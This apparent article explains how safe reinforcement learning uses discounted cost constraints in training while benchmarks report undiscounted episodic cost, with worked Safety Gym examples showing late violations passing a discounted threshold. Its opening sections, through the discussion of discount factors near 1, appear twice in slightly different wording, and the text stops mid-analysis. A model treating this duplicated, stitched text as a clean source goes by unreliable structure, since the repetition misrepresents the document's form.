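# Discounted training costs and undiscounted evaluation in deep safe reinforcement learning

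## Discounted, episodic and average cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harm or danger. The aim is then to get as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost within a set limit.

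Most algorithms in the field use a discounted sum of costs, in which later costs count for less, while the usual benchmarks count every cost equally. The two totals can differ, so an agent may meet the limit used in training but exceed the one used in evaluation.

### A robot on a floor with hazard zones

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym, a set of tasks such as driving a small robot across a floor to a goal. Circles on the floor mark hazard zones. The robot can drive through these zones, and sometimes that is the shortest route. The default cost is 1 on each step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 on every other step. The robot receives a separate reward for progress towards the goal.

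Suppose the robot takes 1,000 steps, which make up one episode, and then starts again on a rearranged floor. The robot chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, or state. Training changes the policy but not the reward or the cost.

With a cost budget, the designer states the acceptable outcome and leaves the trade-off between reward and safety to the algorithm. The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but, as Ray and colleagues point out, no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be reckless, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

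The standard formal frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states and a reward function. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget $d$. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

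$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. "Expected" means averaged over the chance in the floor layouts, the robot's movements and the policy itself, so a policy within its budget can still overrun it in a single bad episode.

A CMDP can add up the costs in $J_C$ over time in different ways. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a discounted sum, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a long-run average, and *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs has separate chapters on discounted, average and total cost, judging by Routledge's contents list.

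### The three criteria

Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, counting from 0. The discounted cost uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies a cost $t$ steps after the start by $\gamma^t$:

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right].$$

The episodic cost is the plain sum over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right].$$

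The average cost is the cost per step of a run that never ends:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\right].$$

If an episode ends at step $T$, the discounted sum also stops at $T$. For 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, this cutoff hardly matters, since later steps could add at most 0.0043.

The three costs are on different scales. A robot that is unsafe on one step in ten, spread evenly through a 1,000-step episode, has an episodic cost of 100, a discounted cost of about 10 (at $\gamma = 0.99$) and an average cost of 0.1. A budget therefore means little without its criterion. A budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode under episodic cost, but about 250 evenly spread ones under discounted cost. How the costs compare also depends on when the unsafe steps occur. Suppose another robot starts inside a hazard zone, takes 30 steps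 to get out, and then stays out. Its episodic cost is 30 and its discounted cost is nearly the same, about 26, because all the unsafe steps come early. Its average cost is zero, because the average is taken over an infinite run, where 30 unsafe steps make no difference.

The literature does not always distinguish episodic from discounted cost. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes an "episodic constraint" on the cost of the whole trajectory but writes it as an infinite discounted sum. Below, "episodic" always means undiscounted.

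How much the discounted sum can hold follows from the geometric series. If every step costs 1, the total is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to just under 100, against an episodic cost of 1,000 for the same behaviour. As $T$ grows the sum approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, and that figure is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which discounted costs still count for much. It is not a sharp edge. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight and the first 500 carry more than 99%. The weights of single steps look like this:

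| Step of the unsafe act | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 | Weight in the episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 999 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, one unsafe step at the start weighs as much as about 150 unsafe steps around the middle of the episode. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) say in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that 0.99 is the most common discount factor in many simulated robot-control tasks, and they contrast its effective horizon of 100 steps with an evaluation horizon of 1,000.

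As $\gamma$ goes to 1, the discounted sum up to step $T$ becomes the episodic cost. Over an infinite run, the discounted cost multiplied by $1-\gamma$ approaches the average cost in the same limit, a classical result that *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) restates for rewards. Practical algorithms mostly keep $\gamma$ well short of 1.

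### Critics, advantages and the price of a cost

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know which actions lead to costs later on. The total for the episode does not tell it that: 40 unsafe steps in an episode may trace back to one wrong turn or to twenty. Most algorithms therefore train a second neural network, the cost critic, to predict future cost. One version takes a state $s$ and predicts the discounted cost from there on if the robot keeps to its policy, written $V_C(s)$. The other takes a state and an action and predicts the discounted cost if the robot first takes that action and then keeps to its policy, written $Q_C(s,a)$. The difference between them is the cost advantage,

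$$A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s).$$

Suppose the robot is at the edge of a hazard zone, where its usual behaviour leads to a future cost of 3. If driving straight on leads to a future cost of 7 and turning away leads to 1, their cost advantages are 4 and −2 respectively. Achiam and colleagues define all of these quantities for costs in the same way as the standard definitions for rewards, including the discounting.

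The algorithm still has to weigh cost against reward, and many algorithms do so with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price per unit of cost. The policy trains to maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and meanwhile $\lambda$ itself moves:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. If the budget is 25 and the robot currently incurs 40, the price goes up by $15\eta$; if it incurs 10, the price comes down by the same amount, though never below zero. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the everyday version: a self-driving car pays a fine for each collision, and the fine rises until the car meets the acceptable collision rate.

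### Why training discounts at all

There are several obstacles to setting $\gamma$ to 1 and training directly on the episodic cost, even if that is the cost that ultimately matters.

The textbook reason for discounting is that it keeps sums finite. A robot that runs forever and occasionally touches a hazard zone accumulates infinite total cost, but its discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ when each step costs at most 1. This reason doesn't apply to episodes of fixed length, because the undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps, for example, is at most 1,000. Discounting in that setting has to be justified by its practical benefits for learning.

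Discounting helps keep critics stable. A critic usually learns by bootstrapping. Its target is the cost of the current step plus $\gamma$ times its own prediction for the next state, so it can learn before the episode ends. Any error in that prediction passes into the new estimate, shrunk by the factor $\gamma$. An error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each update can build up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $1{,}000\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.999$. At $\gamma = 1$, the error passed on no longer shrinks. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that errors spread more strongly at high discount factors and that the risk of instability and overestimation is greater close to 1. Cost critics can have this problem too. In *SaFormer* (2023), two algorithms that learn from fixed data became "extremely unstable" with a cost discount factor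 of 1.

Discounting also reduces variance. A turn the robot makes at step 10 has little to do with whether it clips a hazard zone at step 800, yet an undiscounted sum attributes everything that happens after the turn to it, and most of that is chance. Discounting removes most of this noise, along with any real influence the early turn had. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) is unusually explicit about this tradeoff. It poses an undiscounted problem and uses $\gamma$ only as an algorithm parameter that reduces variance but introduces bias.

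Discounted constraints are also used partly for convenience. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes their popularity to having the same form as the reward objective, though it allows the cost its own discount factor. When both use the same factor, the reward and the weighted cost can be combined into one signal, and the mathematics of the unconstrained problem still applies.

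One compromise is to use a discount factor just below 1, but Tang and colleagues find that simply raising the factor this way rarely works well. For an episode of $T$ steps they consider $1 - 1/T$, which is 0.999 for our robot and would give even the last step a weight of about 0.37. They suspect that the cause is higher variance, or a shrinking gap between the predicted values of good and bad actions. Zhang and Ross describe a similar problem with average reward. In theory, a large enough discount factor yields a policy that is also optimal for the long-run average, but they cite earlier findings that leading algorithms typically break down when the factor gets too close to 1. Both papers are about rewards, but cost critics learn in the same way, so I expect the same problem with costs. The *SaFormer* result also suggests this.

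## Discounted, episodic and average cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which indicates harm or danger. The aim is then to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost within a budget.

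Most algorithms in the field use a discounted sum of costs, in which later costs count for less, while the usual benchmarks weight all costs equally. An agent may therefore stay within the limit it trained under and still exceed the limit in the results table.

### A robot on a floor with hazard zones

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym, a set of tasks such as driving a small robot across a floor to a goal. Circles on the floor mark hazard zones, which the robot can drive through, and sometimes that is the shortest route. By default, the cost is 1 on each step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 on every other step. The robot receives a separate reward for progress towards the goal.

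Suppose the robot takes 1,000 steps and then starts again on a rearranged floor. Those 1,000 steps are one episode. The robot's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, or state. Training changes the policy but not the reward and cost functions.

Instead of using a separate cost, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. However, Ray and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to determine before training what penalty will produce a desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. With a budget, the designer specifies the acceptable outcome and leaves the trade-off to the algorithm.

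The standard formal frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states and a reward function. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget $d$. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

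$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. "Expected" refers to an average over the chance in the floor layouts, the robot's movements and the policy itself, so a policy within its budget can still overrun it in a single bad episode.

This framework leaves open how $J_C$ adds up costs over time. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) discounts them, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a long-run average, and *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps. All three formulations are CMDPs. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs appears, from Routledge's contents list, to have separate chapters on discounted, average and total cost.

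### The three criteria

Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, counting from 0. The discounted cost uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies a cost $t$ steps after the start by $\gamma^t$:

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right].$$

The episodic cost is the plain sum over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right].$$

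The average cost is the cost per step of a run that never ends:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\right].$$

If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the discounted sum stops there too. With 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, stopping there hardly matters, because later steps could add at most 0.0043.

The three costs are on different scales. A robot that is unsafe on one step in ten, spread evenly through a 1000-step episode, has an episodic cost of 100, a discounted cost of about 10 (at $\gamma = 0.99$) and an average cost of 0.1. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its criterion. A budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode under episodic cost, but about 250 evenly spread ones under discounted cost. The criteria also treat the timing of costs differently. Suppose another robot starts inside a hazard zone,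 needs 30 steps to get out, and never enters one again. Its episodic cost is 30, and its discounted cost is nearly the same, about 26, because all the costs come early. Its average cost is zero because the average is taken over an infinite run, where 30 unsafe steps have no effect.

Papers do not always distinguish these terms. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses "episodic constraint" for a constraint on the cost of the whole trajectory, but writes that cost as an infinite discounted sum. Below, "episodic" always means undiscounted.

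How much the discounted sum can hold follows from the geometric series. If every step costs 1, the total is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to just under 100, against an episodic cost of 1,000 for the same behaviour. As $T$ grows the sum approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, and that figure is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which discounted costs still count for much. It is not a sharp edge. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight and the first 500 carry more than 99%. The weights of single steps look like this:

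| Step of the unsafe act | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 | Weight in the episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 999 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a single unsafe step at the start weighs as much as about 150 unsafe steps around the middle of the episode. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) report in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that 0.99 is the most common discount factor in many simulated robot-control tasks. They contrast its effective horizon of 100 steps with an evaluation horizon of 1,000.

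Both the episodic cost and the average cost can be obtained from the discounted cost by letting $\gamma$ go to 1. The discounted sum over the first $T$ steps becomes the episodic cost. Over an infinite run, the discounted cost multiplied by $1-\gamma$ approaches the average cost. Zhang and Ross (2021) restate this classical result for rewards in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*.

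### Critics, advantages and the price of a cost

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know which actions lead to costs later on. The total for the episode is too coarse for that: 40 unsafe steps may trace back to one wrong turn or to twenty. Many algorithms therefore train a second neural network, the cost critic, to predict future cost. One version takes a state $s$ and predicts $V_C(s)$, the discounted cost from there on if the robot keeps to its policy. Another takes a state and an action and predicts $Q_C(s,a)$, the discounted cost if the robot first takes that action and only then goes back to its policy. The difference is the cost advantage,

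$$A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s).$$

Suppose the robot is at the edge of a hazard zone, where its usual behaviour leads to a future cost of 3. If driving straight on leads to a cost of 7, that action has a cost advantage of 4. If turning away leads to a cost of 1, its advantage is −2. Achiam and colleagues define all of these quantities for costs exactly as they do for rewards, including the discounting.

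The algorithm still has to weigh cost against reward. A common tool is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price per unit of cost. The policy trains to maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and meanwhile $\lambda$ itself moves:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. If the budget is 25 and the robot currently incurs 40, the price goes up by $15\eta$; if it incurs 10, the price comes down by the same amount, though never below zero. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the everyday version: a self-driving car pays a fine for each collision, and the fine rises until the car meets the acceptable collision rate.

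### Why training discounts at all

If the episodic cost is what counts in the end, why not set $\gamma$ to 1 and train on that?

The textbook reason for discounting is that it keeps sums finite. With a cost of at most 1 per step, a robot that runs forever and occasionally touches a hazard zone accumulates an infinite total cost, but its discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. This reason doesn't apply to episodes of fixed length, because the undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps is at most 1,000. The case for discounting there has to rest on how well the networks learn.

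Critics usually learn by bootstrapping, where the training target is the cost of the current step plus $\gamma$ times the critic's own prediction for the next state. Any error in that prediction carries into the new estimate, multiplied by $\gamma$. If each update adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the total can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $1{,}000\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.999$. At $\gamma = 1$, the errors no longer shrink. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how errors spread more strongly at high discount factors and reports a greater risk of instability and overestimation close to 1. In *SaFormer* (2023), two algorithms that rely on cost critics also became "extremely unstable" with a cost discount factor of 1.

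Discounting also reduces variance. Whether the robot clips a hazard zone at step 800 has little to do with a turn it made at step 10, but an undiscounted sum attributes everything that happens afterwards to that turn, most of which is chance. Discounting removes most of this noise, along with any real influence the early turn had. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) treats the problem as undiscounted and uses $\gamma$ only as an algorithm parameter that reduces variance but adds bias.

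Discounted costs are also used partly for convenience. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say the discounted constraint is popular partly because it has the same form as the reward objective. They allow the cost its own discount factor, but when cost and reward use the same factor, the reward and the weighted cost can be combined into a single signal that one ordinary critic can predict.

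A natural compromise is a discount factor just below 1. For an episode of $T$ steps, Tang and colleagues consider factors of at least $1 - 1/T$. For the robot, the minimum is 0.999, which would still give the last step a weight of about 0.37. They find that simply raising the factor this way rarely works well, and suspect higher variance or a shrinking gap between the predicted values of good and bad actions. Zhang and Ross describe the same problem for average reward. In theory, a large enough discount factor yields a policy that is also optimal for the long-run average, but researchers have seen leading algorithms break down when the factor gets too close to 1. Both papers study rewards, but cost critics learn in the same way, so there is reason to expect the same problem with costs, and the *SaFormer* result gives some support for this.

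### Where the training data come from

How an algorithm gathers experience also affects which total it can measure. An on-policy algorithm runs the current policy, learns from those steps and then collects new ones. Because it has complete episodes from the current policy, it can estimate the episodic cost by adding up the 1,000 costs in each, whatever discount factor its critic uses.

An off-policy algorithm learns about a target policy from steps taken by a different policy, called the behaviour policy. The behaviour policies are often earlier versions of the agent, whose steps are stored and reused. This reduces the need for new data, but the total cost of an old episode reflects the policy that produced it. To estimate the current policy's cost, the algorithm therefore typically uses its critic. Because the critic predicts a discounted cost, the algorithm also needs a discounted threshold.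 *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), for example, computes this threshold by assuming that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode.

Offline training uses only a fixed set of recorded data. Wachi and colleagues note that the training itself poses no risk, because the agent never interacts with the real environment. For the same reason, the algorithm cannot run a new policy to count its unsafe steps.

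### The training constraint and the reported number

The gap between training and evaluation also occurs outside safe reinforcement learning. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) observes that deep reinforcement learning nearly always discounts, even when the true goal is an undiscounted sum. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that researchers report undiscounted scores on Atari games, although most agents do not optimize them. Castro allows that this may even be desirable, as a kind of test setting, and asks that papers state the discount factors for both training and evaluation.

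The mismatch between discounted training and undiscounted evaluation matters more for costs than for rewards. Discounting gives an agent a reason to reach rewards sooner, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and this is often desirable. Discounting costs also gives the agent a reason to delay them. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe step counts 63% less if the agent delays it by 100 steps. A mismatch in the reward may leave the agent with a somewhat lower score, but a mismatch in the cost changes which policies are admissible, because policies must keep their cost within a budget.

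The training constraint and the reported number are different functions of the same policy. Because no discount weight exceeds 1, an episode's discounted cost is never larger than its episodic cost, so a policy that keeps its episodic cost under 25 also keeps its discounted cost under 25. A policy that keeps its discounted cost under 25 can still have an episodic cost above 25, and how far above depends on when in the episode the unsafe steps occur.

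## A worked example: 500 late violations under a discounted threshold

This example uses episodes of $T = 1{,}000$ steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and an episodic budget of 25 unsafe steps to show how far apart the two criteria can be. The episode length and budget are standard, and Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use both for all their tasks in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They also train value functions on discounted targets and evaluate policies on undiscounted totals.

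Suppose training limits the discounted cost to at most 2.5. This is the discounted cost of 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over the episode. *Feasible Actor-Critic* assumes this even spacing in its conversion formula.

### Three policies

The late policy drives safely for 500 steps and is then unsafe on every step until the episode ends. Its episodic cost is 500, twenty times the budget. Its discounted cost is

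$$\sum_{t=500}^{999} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^{500} - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} = \frac{0.00657 - 0.00004}{0.01} \approx 0.65,$$

about a quarter of the threshold, so the policy passes.

The early policy is unsafe on the first 25 steps and never again. Its episodic cost is exactly 25, which is within the budget, but its discounted cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{24} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{25}}{0.01} = \frac{1 - 0.778}{0.01} \approx 22.2,$$

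nearly nine times the threshold.

The even policy meets both limits. It has a 1 in 40 chance of being unsafe on each step, so its expected episodic cost is $1{,}000/40 = 25$ and its expected discounted cost is $0.025 \times 99.996 \approx 2.4999$.

| Policy | Episodic cost (budget 25) | Discounted cost (threshold 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Late: unsafe on the last 500 steps | 500, fails | 0.65, passes |
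| Early: unsafe on the first 25 steps | 25, passes | 22.2, fails |
| Even: 1 in 40 chance on every step | 25, passes | 2.4999, passes |

A training algorithm that enforced the discounted constraint perfectly would accept the late policy and reject the early one, even though the late policy is unsafe twenty times as often.

Even when violations are evenly spaced, whether a policy passes can depend on when they start. A policy that is unsafe on every 40th step, starting at step 0, also has 25 evenly spaced violations, but its discounted cost is 3.02, so it fails. If the same pattern starts at step 20, the discounted cost falls to 2.47 and the policy passes. The shift matters because the first one or two violations make up so much of the discounted cost.

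Most policies choose actions from the current state alone and have no clock, but their violations can still cluster after step 500 if late states differ from early ones. A delivery robot might cross an empty hall first and a crowded loading bay afterwards, or a machine might drift slowly towards a limit and then stay beyond it. If situations are similar throughout the episode, unsafe steps will tend to fall more evenly and the two criteria will agree better. Whether training would produce a late policy also depends on how the gradient updates weight late states, and many implementations do not weight them as the discounted formula prescribes.

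### What each criterion implies about the other

Every weight $\gamma^t$ within the episode lies between $\gamma^{T-1}$, the weight of the last step, and 1, the weight of the first. Because costs are never negative, multiplying each cost by its weight and adding up gives

$$J_\gamma(\pi) \;\le\; J_T(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}\, J_\gamma(\pi).$$

By the left half, an episodic cost within 25 guarantees a discounted cost within 25. It does not guarantee a discounted cost within 2.5, as the early policy shows. Once the designer has converted the budget from 25 to 2.5, neither constraint implies the other.

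The right half is much weaker. Here $1/\gamma^{T-1}$ is $1/0.99^{999}$, or about 22,900, so a discounted cost of 2.5 guarantees only that the episodic cost is below about 57,000. The episodic cost can never exceed 1,000 anyway, because an episode has 1,000 steps and the cost per step is at most 1. No smaller factor works for every policy, because if a policy's only possible violation comes on the last step, its episodic cost is exactly $1/\gamma^{T-1}$ times its discounted cost.

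The cap of 1 per step gives a more useful answer for a particular threshold. To fit in as many unsafe steps as possible, a policy should place them where they weigh least, in one block at the end. The largest block that fits under each threshold is:

| Discounted threshold | Origin of the threshold | Most unsafe steps in an episode |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | episodic budget, unconverted | 862 |
| 2.5 | even-spread conversion | 633 |
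| 0.01 | close to zero | 119 |
| 0.00109 | $25 \times 0.99^{999}$ | 22 |
| 0 | zero budget | 0 |

Converting the budget from 25 to 2.5 makes the constraint ten times stricter for a policy with evenly spread violations, but lowers the worst case only from 862 unsafe steps to 633.

Most of the mismatch between the discounted threshold and the episodic budget comes from the short effective horizon. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 removes most of it but makes the cost critic harder to train. The even-spread conversion then gives a threshold of about 15.8. The late policy now has a discounted cost of 239 and fails, and no policy that passes can have more than 42 unsafe steps. The early policy, with a discounted cost of 24.7, still fails despite meeting the episodic budget.

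### The threshold that would guarantee the budget

The right half of the inequality also shows how to make the discounted constraint safe. If the discounted cost is at most $d\,\gamma^{T-1}$, then the episodic cost is at most $d$. For $d = 25$ the threshold is

$$25 \times 0.99^{999} \approx 0.00109.$$

This is slightly stricter than necessary. A policy that is unsafe on each of the last 25 steps has a discounted cost of 0.00123, the lowest possible for an episodic cost of 25, so any threshold below 0.00123 would be enough.

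Nobody would want to train with such a threshold, because it has to forbid almost all early violations to exclude late ones. If violations are spread evenly over the episode, the policy is allowed only one unsafe step in about 92 episodes, although the designer would accept 25 in every episode. If they all occur on the first step, the limit is one violation in about 917 episodes.

The threshold is also too small to check in practice. Suppose the algorithm estimates the discounted cost from 20 complete episodes before each update. One unsafe step in the first 380 steps of any episode puts the average above the threshold of 0.00109. If none of the 20 episodes contains an unsafe step, the estimate is zero, but the true discounted cost could still be many times the threshold. Confirming that a policy complies would take thousands of episodes per update.

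At $\gamma = 0.999$ the guaranteeing threshold is 9.2, which is usable. It allows about 14.5 evenly spread violations per episode, so the designer gives up some of the budget to ensure that violations stay within it whatever their timing.

### A budget of zero

The conversion problem disappears when the budget is zero. For any discount factor $\gamma$ above 0, every weight $\gamma^t$ is positive, so a discounted sum of non-negative costs is zero only if every cost is zero. A policy therefore has a discounted cost of zero exactly when its episodic cost is zero, which means that the probability of any violation is zero.

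*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to pose hard safety requirements as ordinary discounted problems. It accepts positive budgets for soft constraints such as battery use or wear, since some of each is normal. But it argues that no amount of failure is acceptable for collisions with people, and that a positive budget confuses the problem statement with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. In support, it reports that the level of violation needed for learning to progress varies greatly between tasks, from about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 in tasks with a speed limit. A budget of 25 or 10 would then reflect the task's difficulty more than anyone's view of acceptable risk.

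A zero budget is difficult for existing algorithms. Since costs can't be negative, a Lagrange multiplier can only rise or stay the same, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. When Constrained Policy Optimization finds no policy within reach that meets the budget, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Under a zero budget this can go on for most of training, and the robot may learn to avoid hazards by not doing its task.

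Wagner and colleagues propose a method that requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction (0.75 in the main experiments) of the largest available cost reduction. It computes the step that would raise reward most and the step that would lower cost most, both within a limit on how far the policy may change at once. It then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to reach the required fraction. For problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealized version converges to zero cost and the best reward among zero-cost policies, if any exist.

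The experiments compare this method with ten others on Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, with every cost limit set to 0. The new method came close to this limit in the easier tasks. It had no violations in 99% of episodes when a simulated car had to circle within boundaries, and in practically all episodes when a one-legged hopper had to obey a speed limit. In the hardest version of the goal-reaching task, the point robot had no violations in 68% of episodes, and the average episodic cost was 18. C-TRPO had the highest share of violation-free episodes in that task, at 88%, but its average reward was negative because its robot tended to move away from the goal. None of the methods met the limit of zero in this task.

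Wagner and colleagues also reran four of the older methods with a limit of 15. In the circling task, the share of clean episodes under Constrained Policy Optimization fell from 99% to 54%, while its reward from clean episodes alone rose from about 1 to 8.3. The positive limit made the robot less safe, but it also got the robot to do the task. This result doesn't fit their claim that such losses of safety on the easier tasks brought no substantial gain in reward.

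The discounted and undiscounted costs agree exactly at zero, but this is of limited help to an algorithm that only gets near zero. An episode with a discounted cost of 0.01 can still end with 119 unsafe steps. A single violation at step 900 adds $0.99^{900}$, or about 0.0001, to the discounted cost from the start. To detect the violation from there, a cost critic would have to distinguish 0.0001 from 0, and its ordinary prediction errors are likely to be far larger. The critic can still detect the danger from nearby states, because the same violation contributes 0.90 when it is ten steps away. But it loses the link to early decisions, such as a wrong turn at step 10 that makes the violation unavoidable.

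Dropping the critic does not remove this problem. The main version of Wagner and colleagues' method adds up the costs that actually followed each action, but it still discounts them at 0.99. With the fraction set to 0.75 in both, 68% of this version's episodes in the goal task were clean, against 51% for a version with critics. Raising the fraction to 0.8 in the version with critics brought it to 69%, with similar reward. The main practical advantage of leaving out the critics was that each update took about a thirtieth of the time. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates. The robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns nothing from a near miss.

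### Limiting the probability of any violation

A third kind of requirement, between a budget of 25 and a budget of zero, is a small but positive limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. A limit on expected cost does not express this directly. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, even though one episode in ten goes badly wrong.

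A joint chance constraint, as Wachi and colleagues use the term, limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. They note that most researchers replace it with something easier to solve. A replacement is conservative if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint. Two recent papers examine whether a discounted cost constraint can be a conservative replacement.

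#### A bound on the shortfall

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a humanoid robot and a small drone. They want the probability of leaving a safe set of states during an episode to be at most $\delta$. Their cost function charges $1 - \delta/T$ for an unsafe step and $-\delta/T$ for a safe one, and the constraint is that the discounted sum must not exceed zero. Moving the constant to the other side turns this into a limit on the discounted number of unsafe steps:

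$$J_\gamma(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t = \frac{\delta}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the even-spread conversion again, with an episodic budget of $\delta$ unsafe steps in place of 25.

The proof needs two steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, by the union bound: the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The expected number is in turn at most $1/\gamma^{T-1}$ times the discounted number. Together with the constraint, this gives

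$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; J_T(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{J_\gamma(\pi)}{\gamma^{T-1}} \;\le\; \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$, the factor $\kappa$ is 1 and the requirement holds exactly. When $\gamma < 1$, the policy can miss it by up to $\delta(\kappa(\gamma) - 1)$. For a fixed episode length, this shortfall is of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

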